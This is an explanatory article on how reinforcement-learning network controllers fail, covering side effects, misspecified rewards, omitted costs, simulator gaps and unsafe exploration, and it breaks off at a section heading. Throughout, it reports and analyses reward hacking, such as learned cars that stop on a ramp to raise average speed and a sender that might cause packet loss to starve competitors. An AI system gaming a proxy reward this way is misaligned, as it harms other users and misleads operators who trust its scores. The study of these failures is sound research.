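# How Reinforcement Learning Controllers Fail in Communication Networks: Side Effects, Wrong Rewards, Simulator Gaps and Unsafe Exploration

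## Learning controllers in networks and the four ways they can do harm

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores their results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Network researchers have experimented with it since the 1990s. Since the late 2010s they have combined it with deep neural networks to build controllers, which map measurements of a network to an action such as a sending rate, a video bitrate or an antenna angle. Engineers usually train a controller outside the network where it will run. Once deployed, it can damage other people's traffic or serve its own users badly, sometimes while its score stays high.

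### One control step

A server sending a large file over a shared link must transmit fast enough to keep the link busy without overloading it. This task is called congestion control. The server does not know the link's capacity or how many other senders are using it, so it must choose its rate using only the acknowledgements that the receiver returns for packets that arrive. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) treats congestion control as a reinforcement learning problem, and its controller, Aurora, is simple enough to follow through a whole step.

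Aurora divides time into short intervals and holds the sending rate constant within each. After an interval the sender computes three statistics: how quickly latency is rising or falling, the ratio of current latency to the lowest latency so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The last few sets of these statistics form the *state*. A neural network maps the state to a number *a*, the *action*. If *a* is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025*a*; if negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025*a*. The mapping from states to actions is the *policy*, and training consists in adjusting it. When the acknowledgements for the new rate come back, the sender computes the *reward*:

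10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets that drew no acknowledgement.

An invented example shows why a single reward is a poor guide. Suppose the link carries 300 packets per second, has no other traffic for the moment, and takes 0.1 seconds to deliver a packet and return its acknowledgement when there is no queue. At 280 packets per second, the sender's reward is 2,800 − 100 = 2,700. Seven actions of size 1 raise its rate to about 330. The link still delivers only 300, so 30 packets join a queue each second. During the first second, average latency is about 0.15 seconds and the reward rises to 2,850. After five seconds, 150 packets are waiting, latency has reached 0.6 seconds and the reward has fallen to 2,400. If the queue can hold only 150 packets, the link then discards one packet in eleven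 and the reward falls to about 2,220. If the sender then returns to 280, the queue drains at only 20 packets per second and takes seven and a half seconds to clear.

For this reason training aims to maximise the *discounted return*, the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one when γ = 0.99, while a reward five steps away counts for about 3 per cent when γ = 0.5. Jay and colleagues found that training with γ = 0 produced no useful policy, γ = 0.5 eventually gave a reasonable one, and γ = 0.99 gave good results much sooner.

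### The control tasks and their yardsticks

Researchers usually test learned network controllers on congestion control, adaptive bitrate streaming (ABR) and load balancing, and *NetRL* (2026) still uses all three. In ABR, a server stores a video as short chunks, each at several levels of compression, and the player picks a level for every chunk. In the standard model, set out in *ReForge* (2026), the player's buffer of downloaded video drains while the next chunk arrives, playback stalls if the buffer runs empty, and the reward balances picture quality against stalls and abrupt changes of quality. A load balancer assigns each incoming request to one of several servers. It keeps an estimate of the work it has sent to each server but does not directly observe how busy the servers are, as *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki,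 2026) points out.

Mobile networks have two further tasks for learning controllers. One is setting antenna tilt, the angle at which a base station's beam points below the horizontal. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a small downtilt covers a larger area at lower capacity, while a large one raises capacity close by but risks coverage holes, where phones get no usable signal. Each cell's tilt also changes the interference in neighbouring cells. The other task is radio resource allocation, which divides a base station's frequencies, transmission time and power among users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and related work in O-RAN, a mobile-network architecture with open interfaces through which separate control applications can adjust the radio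 network, some of them in under a second. These applications act on measurements that arrive late and in aggregate, and several may act on the same resources at once. *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (2022) warns that rewards from users' devices also arrive after an uncertain delay, which can disrupt training.

A learned controller's score means little without a conventional controller's score to compare it with. For congestion control, the usual baselines are Cubic and BBR. Cubic, the Linux default, treats packet loss as its main sign of congestion and slows down when loss occurs. BBR estimates the capacity of the narrowest link and the round-trip time (RTT), the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. Multiplying the two gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data in flight that fills the path without queueing. On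 the invented link above, the BDP is 300 × 0.1 = 30 packets. For streaming, the usual baseline is the buffer-based rule, which *SABR* (2025) describes as a simple heuristic that sets the bitrate by how full the buffer is. For load balancing, baselines include rules such as "join the shortest queue".

### Where training happens

Learning takes many steps, and the early ones are mostly bad. *Emulation vs Simulation* (Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues, 2026), a study of test methods for satellite links, reports that learning agents tend to favour very large congestion windows early in training. The window limits how much unacknowledged data a sender can have in transit, so these agents send more packets than the path can handle. In a simulator, the surplus wastes memory and sometimes crashes the program, while on a real link it would queue ahead of other users' packets and delay them.

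A simulator models a network's behaviour without running the real networking software. It takes few computing resources, can run faster than real time, and gives identical results when the random seeds are identical. Jay and colleagues wrote theirs in a few hundred lines of Python. Each link has a single sender and is described by its capacity, latency, queue size and random loss rate. The program draws new values for these from fixed ranges, such as 100 to 500 packets per second for capacity. Much larger simulators also have gaps. Valentine and colleagues found that OMNeT++ with its INET library, which is widely used in research, lacked pacing, the even spacing of packets that BBR relies on, and they had to add it themselves.

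An emulator runs real networking software, typically the Linux kernel's, in real time over artificially shaped links. It therefore reproduces effects that simulators tend to miss. However, it is hard to scale up, and timing noise in the host machine prevents any two runs from matching exactly. A third option is to learn from recorded data, in which a trusted controller has already made every decision. This learning does not affect the network, but the log contains only the results of that controller's decisions. The method that Vannella and colleagues adopted for antenna tilt deals with this limitation by keeping the trusted controller's choices wherever the log has few examples.

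Training methods vary even within congestion control. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) report in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that Aurora trains in its own simulator, Orca and Astraea train in an application that works with the Linux kernel, and Sage learns from traces of conventional controllers. For slower tasks, the time that training on the real network takes matters as much as the risk. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning Training over Digital Twin Enabled Multi-fidelity Networks* (2026) considers a base station that changes its tilt only once every *N* time slots, so each training example from the physical network takes *N* slots to collect. A digital twin, a simulated copy that engineers keep in step with the real network, can supply examples instead, but they may contain errors. The sim-to-real gap is the performance that a controller loses when it moves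 from its training simulator to the real network.

### Four ways to do harm

All three terms of Aurora's reward concern its own packets. Harm to other senders' packets is a *side effect*, meaning damage to something for which the reward has no term. Jay and colleagues warned that their agent might not be friendly to older protocols, and that an agent trained in competition with them might learn to cause occasional packet loss on purpose, because older protocols slow down when packets go missing and so free up capacity. Under the published reward weights, an extra one per cent of loss lowers the agent's reward by 20 points, as much as 2 packets per second of throughput adds. Leaving latency aside, a burst that causes the agent that much loss would therefore raise its reward if it made a Cubic sender give up more than 2 packets per second. Jay and colleagues did not observe this behaviour in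 Aurora, which trained alone. Training alone does not prevent harm either, because a simulator with one sender has no other traffic to harm. Nothing in training discourages harm, and the controller first encounters competitors on the real network.

A reward is *misspecified* if maximising it can lower the true objective, meaning what the operator and users actually want. In video streaming, for example, *Plume* (2023) notes that the quality term in the reward may be a chunk's bitrate or a more complex measure of how closely the picture resembles the original. Bitrate is simpler to use, but a static scene may look much the same at two bitrates. A controller rewarded for the higher one will download more data and run a greater risk of stalling for a difference that no viewer notices. This fault can go undetected in training. If the simulator contains a single test video in which bitrate and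 visible quality rise together, training scores match viewers' interests, and the two diverge only when the controller streams other videos.

*Omitted costs* are real costs of an action that training leaves out. The standard example is handover, the transfer of a phone from one cell to another, which takes time and signalling. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a handover agent's reward from a throughput penalty and a delay penalty, with no separate term for the handover itself. *xApp Empowered Resource Management for Non-Terrestrial Users in 5G O-RAN Networks* (2026) instead penalizes each change of serving base station. *Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning* (2025) includes handover delay as a separate term in the objective, and *Meta-Learning-Based Handover Management in NextG O-RAN* (2025) counts signalling as well. Some controllers prepare several cells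 in advance, so the signalling they need depends on which cells are already prepared. In *CHOMET* (2025), preparing or releasing a cell requires signalling, but keeping it prepared requires no more.

The reward need not include a separate term for the interruption. If the measured throughput and delay already reflect it, the agent is penalized indirectly. But if the simulator moves phones between cells instantly, the agent isn't penalized at all and may switch far too often once the interruptions are real. The simulator can therefore omit a side effect even when the reward looks complete, which is one reason to treat omitted side effects separately from misspecified rewards, although the two overlap. Valentine and colleagues describe a less visible omission. Simulators that advance from event to event stop their clock while the agent computes its action, so a large, slow neural network incurs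 no penalty in training, and the lag between measurement and action first appears when the controller runs on a real machine.

Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. Common methods do this by choosing at random some of the time. Vannella and colleagues, several of them at the equipment maker Ericsson, call exploration the primary source of unsafety in reinforcement learning, and say that the risk of degraded service has confined such methods for antenna tilt to simulated networks. If each controller in their own simulated network of 21 cells acted at random one time in ten, about two would act at random at every step, and a wrong antenna move can open a coverage hole. *Deep reinforcement learning for RAN optimization and control* (2020) notes that many exploration methods don't account for such risks, and that a sudden collapse in performance on a network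 with millions of customers could be catastrophic.

Training in a simulator lets a controller explore without harming anyone. But differences between the simulator and the real network can bring back the risk of harm, either because engineers must let the controller keep learning after deployment or because a fixed policy acts badly in unfamiliar conditions. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for communicating drones offline to avoid harm during exploration. It adds a shield because drag and radio interference outside the model are still expected to cause unsafe actions. The shield checks each action against live measurements and, if it predicts a violation, substitutes a safe manoeuvre such as hovering with the transmitter off, which reduces throughput. For congestion control, Jay and colleagues similarly proposed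 falling back to a conventional protocol when conditions differ greatly from those in training.

### The vocabulary of 2016

Much of this terminology comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper discusses accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and groups five problems by where the design went wrong. If the designer chose the wrong objective, the result may be side effects or reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to earn a high reward without doing what the designer intended. If the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, the problem is scalable oversight. If the objective is right but the learning process fails, the causes are unsafe exploration or distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The paper's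 running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.

Side effects and exploration carry over to networks almost unchanged, except that the thing damaged is usually another sender, which reacts, rather than a vase. The other categories need adjusting. Misspecified reward is broader than reward hacking, since a badly chosen weight between delay and throughput does damage even if the controller finds no exploit. Omitted costs, which have no heading of their own in the 2016 list, differ from side effects because they typically fall on the controller's own users or operator. Distributional shift corresponds roughly to the sim-to-real gap, which in networks is better treated as a possible cause of all four kinds of harm than as a fifth kind. Scalable oversight has no separate place in the network scheme. Throughput and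 delay are easy to measure, and where the true objective is not, as with a viewer's satisfaction, the problem appears as a misspecified reward. Amodei and colleagues also recommended exploring in simulation as far as possible, but added that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show that a wrong reward or an inaccurate simulator can cause a loss, and sometimes how large the loss can be, but it relies on assumptions that a real network may not meet. Researchers test whether a particular omission causes harm by changing one thing in the laboratory, such as a term in the reward or the presence of a competing sender, and holding the rest fixed. They measure the gap between simulation and real networks, at least under the conditions tested, by running the same controller in a simulator, in an emulator and on hardware.

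Average scores from any of these can hide rare disasters. Hè and colleagues therefore search for network conditions in which a learned controller falls furthest behind the best conventional one under the same conditions. This comparison separates avoidable failures from outages in which every controller would do badly. The search can prove that a failure exists, but it does not estimate how often users would encounter it. Studies of recorded data measure how well a controller can learn without experimenting on users, but their results become less reliable as the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. The harm caused by exploration can be measured only when a controller learns on a running network.

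Trials with live users come closest to showing operators what happens to service under the real mix of conditions, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Mazilu and colleagues observe that on the open internet the route and competing traffic may be unknown or beyond the experimenter's control, and they cite a published test in which it is unclear whether the sender encountered any congestion.

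## What theory predicts about wrong rewards and imperfect simulators

To calculate what a controller will do, theorists model the network as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition model. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The *value* of a policy π, written *J*(π), is its average discounted return. Engineers can get the reward, the transition model, or both wrong. Most of the theory deals with one error at a time, although the two are closely related.

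### When raising the proxy lowers the true return

Suppose that the true objective can itself be written down as a reward function. Every policy then has a true value, *J*true(π), and a value under the reward that engineers actually train on, *J*proxy(π). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the conflict between them. They call two reward functions *hackable*, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

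*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

Training that moves from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. The definition does not require π′ to be the best policy under the proxy, because training often stops before reaching that policy, and nobody can reliably predict which policies it will pass through.

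In a simple example, a learned sender takes *x* Mbps of a 10 Mbps link and a yielding sender gets the remaining 10 − *x*. The operator's true objective is log *x* + log(10 − *x*), with natural logarithms. This objective penalises splits that starve either sender, because an extra megabit counts for more when a sender has little. It reaches its maximum of 3.22 at *x* = 5. A reward of *x* alone always increases with *x*, so training drives *x* towards 10. Between *x* = 5 and *x* = 9, this reward rises from 5 to 9 while the true objective falls from 3.22 to 2.20, and the objective falls without limit as *x* approaches 10.

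An engineer watching both scores would see nothing wrong at first, because both rise as the controller moves from *x* = 1 to *x* = 5. By *x* = 9, the summed utility has fallen back to 2.20, its value at *x* = 1. Skalse and colleagues point to published experiments in which the true reward similarly rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. The damage also depends on what the operator wants. If only total throughput mattered, every split would score 10 and the greedy sender would do no harm. A reward is *trivial* in their sense if it gives every policy the same value, and no proxy can be hackable with respect to such a reward.

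Skalse and colleagues show that, apart from such cases, a safe proxy hardly ever exists. Their result covers any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, provided that the set of policies contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means that around some policy the set also includes every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies in exactly the same order. The set of all policies that choose actions by fixed probabilities in each state meets the condition. So does the set of policies whose value lies within some fixed margin of the best, so considering only good controllers doesn't remove the problem.

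The proof is largely geometric and describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so every reward function has one direction in the space of counts along which value rises fastest. If the proxy's direction differs at all from the true one, some changes to the counts raise the proxy and lower the true value. An open set of policies contains pairs that differ by such a change.

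A proxy reward that is unhackable when the robot acts deterministically can become hackable when it acts at random. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. For example, cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen always scores lower under the proxy, at 0.5, but higher under the true reward, at 1.5.

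The outlook is better for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The finite case includes an operator who lets a learner choose once among a few fixed policies. But the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, so the operator's own proxy may still be hackable.

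The theorem strictly covers finite problems, while latency and sending rate in a network vary continuously. More importantly, it concerns only whether a badly ranked pair of policies exists. The difference between them may be trivial, or they may be far from anything training would find. On the shared link, moving from *x* = 5 to *x* = 5.1 satisfies the definition but lowers the summed utility by just 0.0004. Skalse and colleagues concede that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic.

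Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the older definition too restrictive and propose another. They start from a *base policy*, which in a network could be the conventional controller already in service. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. This rules out, for example, a reward that reverses the true one, which nobody would adopt in good faith. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

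Suppose the conventional sender on the shared link sends at 1, 2, 3 and 4 Mbps equally often. Over those rates, *x* has a correlation of about 0.95 with the summed utility, which averages 2.80. A learned sender that ended at 9 Mbps would have hacked the reward, because its summed utility of 2.20 is below that average. One that stopped at 6 Mbps would not have, because its 3.18 is above the average, even though 5 Mbps would be slightly better. Comparing the learned sender with the old controller in this way seems closer to what an operator wants to know. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy's distribution of states and actions gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

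### A cost that training leaves out

The greedy sender harms others, but a controller can also harm its own users. Suppose a controller moves traffic between two paths and earns 1 unit for each reroute in training. In service, each reroute also interrupts the traffic, which subtracts 3 units. A policy that reroutes 40 times scores +40 in training but 40 × (1 − 3) = −80 in service. A policy that never reroutes scores 0 in both, so training favours the more harmful policy.

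An omitted cost below 1 would have inflated the training score without changing which policy was best. Even when the omitted cost is larger, some reroutes can still be worthwhile. Suppose ten of the 40 reroutes earn 6 units each and the other 30 earn 1 each. Doing all of them scores 90 in training and −30 in service, while doing only the ten good ones scores 60 in training and +30 in service. An operator who banned all rerouting after seeing the loss of 30 would give up a possible gain of 30.

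When the simulator rather than the reward leaves something out, as when it treats handovers as instant, the transition model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this case in nearly the same way as the case of wrong rewards. Two transition models are *exploitable* if, for the same reward, one policy has the higher value under the first model and a different policy has the higher value under the second. The paper proves that any such case can be restated as reward hacking by keeping the true transition model and constructing a suitable wrong reward. A case of reward hacking cannot always be restated as one of a wrong transition model.

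The results about rewards do not carry over directly to simulators, because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and similarly concludes that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. The paper identifies two special cases in which errors about the next state cannot change a policy's value. In one, the discount factor is zero, so only the immediate reward counts. In the other, the reward depends only on the action, and every policy chooses its actions without regard to the state. Congestion control fits neither case, because a sender has to look ahead and respond to what it measures.

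### Two definitions of the sim-to-real gap

The earlier description of the sim-to-real gap, as performance lost in the move to a real network, leaves open what the loss is measured against. Lu and colleagues define it as

*J*real(π*real) − *J*real(π*sim)

where π*real is the best policy for the real network and π*sim is the best policy for the simulator. Both terms are values on the real network, so the gap is the price of having optimised for the wrong environment. It cannot be negative. In practice nobody knows π*real, and Lu and colleagues say that researchers therefore compare the learned policy with the strongest controller available on the physical system, much as searches for worst-case conditions do. An estimate of this kind can come out negative if the learned policy beats the comparison.

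*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, a policy's score in the simulator minus its score in reality. The two quantities can differ considerably. In the first rerouting example, suppose that the simulator omits the interruption and that the best real policy is never to reroute. The gap is then 0 − (−80) = 80 by Lu and colleagues' definition and 40 − (−80) = 120 by Da and colleagues' definition. If a simulator overstated every policy's score by 20, the gap would be 20 by the second definition and zero by the first, because the best policy would stay the same. Paired tests usually measure the second quantity, since that only requires running one controller both in the simulator and in reality.

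Neither definition detects a wrong reward. If the greedy sender is trained in a perfect simulator, it will take the whole link both in simulation and in service, leaving nothing for the other sender. Both gaps will still be zero, because its score is the same in both settings.

### How far a small simulator error can spread

The *simulation lemma* is the standard result on whether a nearly accurate simulator gives a policy a nearly accurate score. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the values of one policy under two transition models, here the simulator's and the real network's, with the same rewards between 0 and 1.

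The lemma needs a measure of how far the models differ. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. Assume that, from every state, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are within ε of each other. Write *P* for the real next-state probabilities when the controller follows its policy from state *s*, and *Q* for the simulated ones. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting the simulated value from the real one cancels the immediate reward and leaves

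*V*real(*s*) − *V*sim(*s*) = γ Σ *P*(*s*′) [*V*real(*s*′) − *V*sim(*s*′)] + γ Σ [*P*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*′)] *V*sim(*s*′)

with both sums over the possible next states *s*′. Let *D* be the largest difference between real and simulated value in any state. The first sum is an average of such differences, so with its factor γ it contributes at most γ*D*. In the second, simulated values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the return from earning 1 at every step for ever. Moving at most ε of probability from one outcome to another can change an average of such values by at most ε/(1 − γ). Hence

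*D* ≤ γ*D* + γε/(1 − γ), and so *D* ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because an error at one step can affect every later step, and the other because an error can occur at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, while the highest possible value is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about long-run performance, even for a simulator that misplaces only one per cent of the probability at each step.

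Part of the weakness lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual derivation adds a fresh error at every step, and over a long run these errors add up to more than the whole of the probability. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least 1 − ε of it survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^*t* remains after *t* steps. With identical rewards, this gives

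*D* ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 49.7 for the same numbers. Without further assumptions no one can improve on this, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that attains it. In network terms, imagine a simulated link that earns 1 at every step for ever, while the real link has a one per cent chance at each step of failing permanently and earning nothing afterwards. The simulated value is 100 and the real one is about 50.3.

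A shorter horizon greatly reduces the possible error in value. At γ = 0.9, the same one per cent error can change a value by at most 0.83 out of 10. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on the tight bound to derive a safe horizon, within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

The lemma concerns a single policy, but training picks the policy that scores best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss, which Lu and colleagues define as the sim-to-real gap, is at most twice the bound. The simulator's estimate can be too low by the full bound for the best real policy and too high by the same amount for the policy that training picks. For the numbers above, twice the bound is about 99.5, so even the improved analysis rules out almost nothing.

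### Why a weak bound is not a forecast

Controllers trained in such simulators will not necessarily lose half their value, because the bound covers the worst pair of environments that an error of size ε allows, and most pairs are far less extreme. If the failing link had an even chance of recovering at each step once down, the real value would be about 98.1 instead of 50.3, even though the simulator would still have the same one per cent error whenever the link is up. The loss would shrink from 49.7 to 1.9 because the link would no longer stay down for ever. Congestion often clears too, though a policy that keeps refilling a queue may prevent this.

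The effect of simulator errors also depends on where they occur. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the transition error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. If an error of 0.01 affects only one per cent of those visits and the rest are exact, the average is 0.0001, and this version's bound is about 2 out of 100. A simulator may therefore be badly wrong about a traffic pattern without much harming a policy that almost never leads to it.

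Errors can also offset one another. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference in value exactly, as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors along the real system's trajectory, some of which may be positive and others negative. The proof then takes absolute values to get the bound, which counts every error as a loss. Because Lobel and Parr's result rules out a better general bound, the paper argues that progress has to come from how engineers fit the simulator.

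Total variation can exaggerate how much a simulator's errors matter in a network. If a simulator predicts a delay of exactly 50 milliseconds and the real delay is exactly 51, the two distributions have no overlap and ε is 1, the largest possible error, even though few controllers would act differently over one millisecond. The real loss can also exceed the bound, because the lemma assumes bounded rewards and a penalty on delay has no bound if an unstable queue can grow forever. A large bound gives no assurance that the controller will work, so engineers have to measure whether it fails.

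### Limits beside the reward

If a single reward is so hard to get right, an obvious alternative is to maximise it subject to explicit limits. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions to the model, each with its own threshold. Lu and colleagues state the problem as maximising *J*(π) subject to

*C*ᵢ(π) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every cost *i*

where *C*ᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of cost *i* and *d*ᵢ is its threshold. On the 10 Mbps link, the operator could keep *x* as the reward and require that the other sender get at least 4 Mbps. The best permitted choice is then *x* = 6, with a summed utility of 3.18, close to the ideal of 3.22.

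The operator could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, but would have to guess its weight in advance. The usual constrained methods adjust the weight during training, raising it when the average cost exceeds the threshold and lowering it, though never below zero, when the cost falls below the threshold. Lu and colleagues caution that these methods meet the limits only in expectation and only after training has converged, so intermediate policies may violate them. Laidlaw and colleagues object more fundamentally that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the right limits and weights. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that rerouting interrupts traffic will not think to penalize or limit the interruptions.

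Even a well-chosen limit may permit disasters if it applies to an average. Suppose an operator allows an average of one second of lost service per hour. A controller that loses one second every hour meets this limit exactly, but so does one that loses nothing in 999 hours out of 1,000 and then 1,000 seconds, nearly 17 minutes, in the remaining hour. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a constrained process keeps only the average cost below its threshold. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes limiting the *outage probability*, the chance that the total cost exceeds a threshold.

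A limit on the outage probability can still fit the constrained framework. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that if each run whose total exceeds the threshold is given a cost of 1 and every other run a cost of 0, the average cost is the outage probability. Whether such a limit catches the erratic controller depends on the threshold and the probability allowed. If no more than one hour in 100 may lose over five seconds, the erratic controller passes easily, because it breaks the threshold in only one hour in 1,000. The rule also counts a six-second outage the same as a 17-minute one.

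*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost over only the worst cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as a way to control rare but severe outcomes. The worst one per cent of 1,000 hours is ten hours. For the erratic controller, these ten hours include one outage of 1,000 seconds and nine hours with no outage, so the average is 100 seconds. For the steady controller, the average is one second. Only the steady controller meets a limit of five seconds on this measure. A CVaR limit is also stricter in general, since any policy that meets it also meets the corresponding limit on outage probability.

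Enforcing such a limit, though, requires observing the bad hours. If each hour independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, a 1,000-hour test has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Simulated hours are easy to generate, but the simulation lemma applies to costs as well as rewards. With a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01, a policy that incurs no cost in the simulator could incur a discounted cost of up to 49.7, out of a possible 100, on the real network.

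## Experiments with rewards that omit or misstate a cost

Theory shows that a flawed reward can rank two policies wrongly, but not that training will find the worse one. In the main controlled study of whether training does so, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and insulin dosing, and an Atari game, but no communication network. They defined a true reward for each, trained controllers on deliberately flawed proxies, and scored the controllers on both the true and proxy rewards.

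Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxy rewards into three kinds. A *misweighted* proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions, for example with too small a penalty for changing lanes. An *ontological* error measures the same goal with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time. Pan and colleagues also count an omitted cost as an ontological error. A *scope* error measures the goal over too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only near a junction. Network engineers can make all three mistakes. They can weight throughput too heavily against delay, use bitrate in place of picture quality, or reward a sender for its own packets alone.

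### The car that never merges

The traffic experiments use Flow, an extension of the road simulator SUMO. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car ahead. The learned controller drives a few autonomous cars. It receives the position and speed of each autonomous car and of the cars directly in front and behind, and sets each autonomous car's acceleration. In the merging scenario, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed.

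Controllers with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. As an invented example, suppose 20 highway cars travel at 10 metres per second and letting one more car in slows everyone to 9. The average speed is 9 if the car merges and 200/21, or about 9.5, if it stays on the ramp, so the proxy reward is higher when the car never moves. Over 900 metres, each of the 21 cars takes 100 seconds if the car merges, for a total of 2,100. Without the merge, the highway cars take only 1,800 seconds in total, but adding the ramp car's waiting time brings the total past 2,100 after five minutes, and it keeps rising.

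Laidlaw and colleagues later trained controllers in the same traffic simulator and reported the true reward, here the negative of total commute time, in thousands. Training on average speed gave −57.38, the median of five runs, while training on the true reward gave −0.93. Autonomous cars that imitated human drivers scored −2.28, so training on average speed made total commute time about 25 times as long as imitation did. That ratio probably depends on how long the simulation runs, since a stopped car never finishes its commute.

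### Larger networks and sudden drops

To see whether more capable controllers do more damage, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size, usually as the controller switched to a qualitatively different behaviour, as with the cars that stopped merging. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of them. Three occurred in the road-traffic simulator and one in the epidemic simulator, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions.

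Three further experiments varied capability in other ways. When the traffic controller could set acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward. The same Atari proxy had done no damage when only the network size varied, so the count of five harmful proxies out of nine may leave out some that do damage when capability varies in another way.

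A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards did little to prevent harm. Over 30 runs of each controller, Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation even in most of the harmful cases, though it was negative for average speed in the merging scenario. Yet when the autonomous cars drove like people, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between speed and short commutes. The proxy failed only for the driving that training produced. A network operator who checked a new reward against logs of the existing controller could be misled in the same way.

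Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiments confirm the harm in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators. They do not retest the sudden drops, because they compare training methods instead of network sizes. They also show that a penalty for departing from familiar behaviour prevented most of the damage. When a controller trained on speed was penalised for departing from the states and actions of the human-driver model, its true reward was −1.15, better than human driving and close to the best result. The penalty helped less with the omitted political cost, because it gave the controller no information about that cost. Training on the proxy scored −29.57, the starting policy −12.26, and training with the cost included −2.65. The best penalised version reached only −10.24, about a fifth of the available improvement over the starting policy.

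### Changing the reward in a mobile network

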